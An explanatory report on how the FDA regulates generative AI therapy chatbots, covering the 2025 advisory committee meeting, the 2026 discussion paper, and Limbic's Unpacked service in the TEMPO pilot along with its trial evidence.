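These requirements do not apply to every chatbot. Software that promotes a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease is not a medical device, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices. A company that sells a chatbot for "wellness" may therefore never have to test it on the people with depression who use it.

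#### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. The main example was a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee wanted study participants to reflect patients in real-world settings and doubted that waitlists were ideal controls. According to the meeting's minutes, members also supported excluding few patients and testing in steps that begin under a clinician's oversight. They wanted studies to report how often a device misses a safety event.

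Patricia Areán, a clinical psychologist who spoke at the meeting, recommended that later trials include people with several conditions, because real patients often have more than one. She also suggested combining tests of whether a treatment can work with tests of how it works in practice, so that research can keep pace with new models.

Committee members were more comfortable using such a device for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression. Starting with mild symptoms is reasonable for a first trial, but it conflicts with the wish to exclude few people. If a maker tests its device only on people with mild depression, the indications should be limited to them until a later trial includes others.

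The Digital Health Advisory Committee's advice does not bind the FDA. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025) says the committee's function is to provide advice and recommendations, and the executive summary states that it is not itself guidance.

#### Changes in 2026

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper covering all generative AI medical devices. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), makers would have to evaluate the finished device and could not rely on tests of the underlying model. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the device is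 closely monitored afterwards.

The paper would not always require a test on patients. Giese lists five ways it proposes to confirm that a device works in clinical conditions:

- running it on stored patient data;
- silent running;
- conversations with trained actors or "representative individuals";
- independent clinicians' judgements of real cases;
- a prospective study, if the risks and the maker's claims warrant one.

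Some devices might therefore qualify with actors, which is defensible for a low-risk tool but weak evidence for one that treats depression.

The comment period closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports hundreds of responses. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from an app company, reports that the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries as of September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

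One therapy chatbot has reached patients through TEMPO, an FDA pilot programme. The FDA may choose not to enforce requirements such as authorisation before sale while the maker collects data from real use. Limbic entered the programme with Unpacked, an AI voice agent that gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Clinicians supervise every patient.

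Giese describes Limbic's 2026 trial with 227 volunteers, the best public evidence behind Unpacked. The volunteers reported problems such as low mood or worry but no risk of harming themselves, and each had a single session with a human therapist, a language model on its own or Limbic's system. Clinicians who did not know what had delivered each session rated therapy quality at 4.5 for Limbic's system and 3.2 for the language models on their own. They also rated Limbic's system above the human therapists. The trial did not measure whether anyone's depression improved.

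Unpacked's patients will probably be older and sicker than those volunteers, though the service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders, and frail people over 80. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that Limbic will collect data on outcomes, safety and how patients use the service. Without a control group, these data cannot show how much of any improvement is due to Unpacked, but they can show how many patients finish the sessions and how often a clinician has to step in. Neither could be measured in the volunteers' single sessions.
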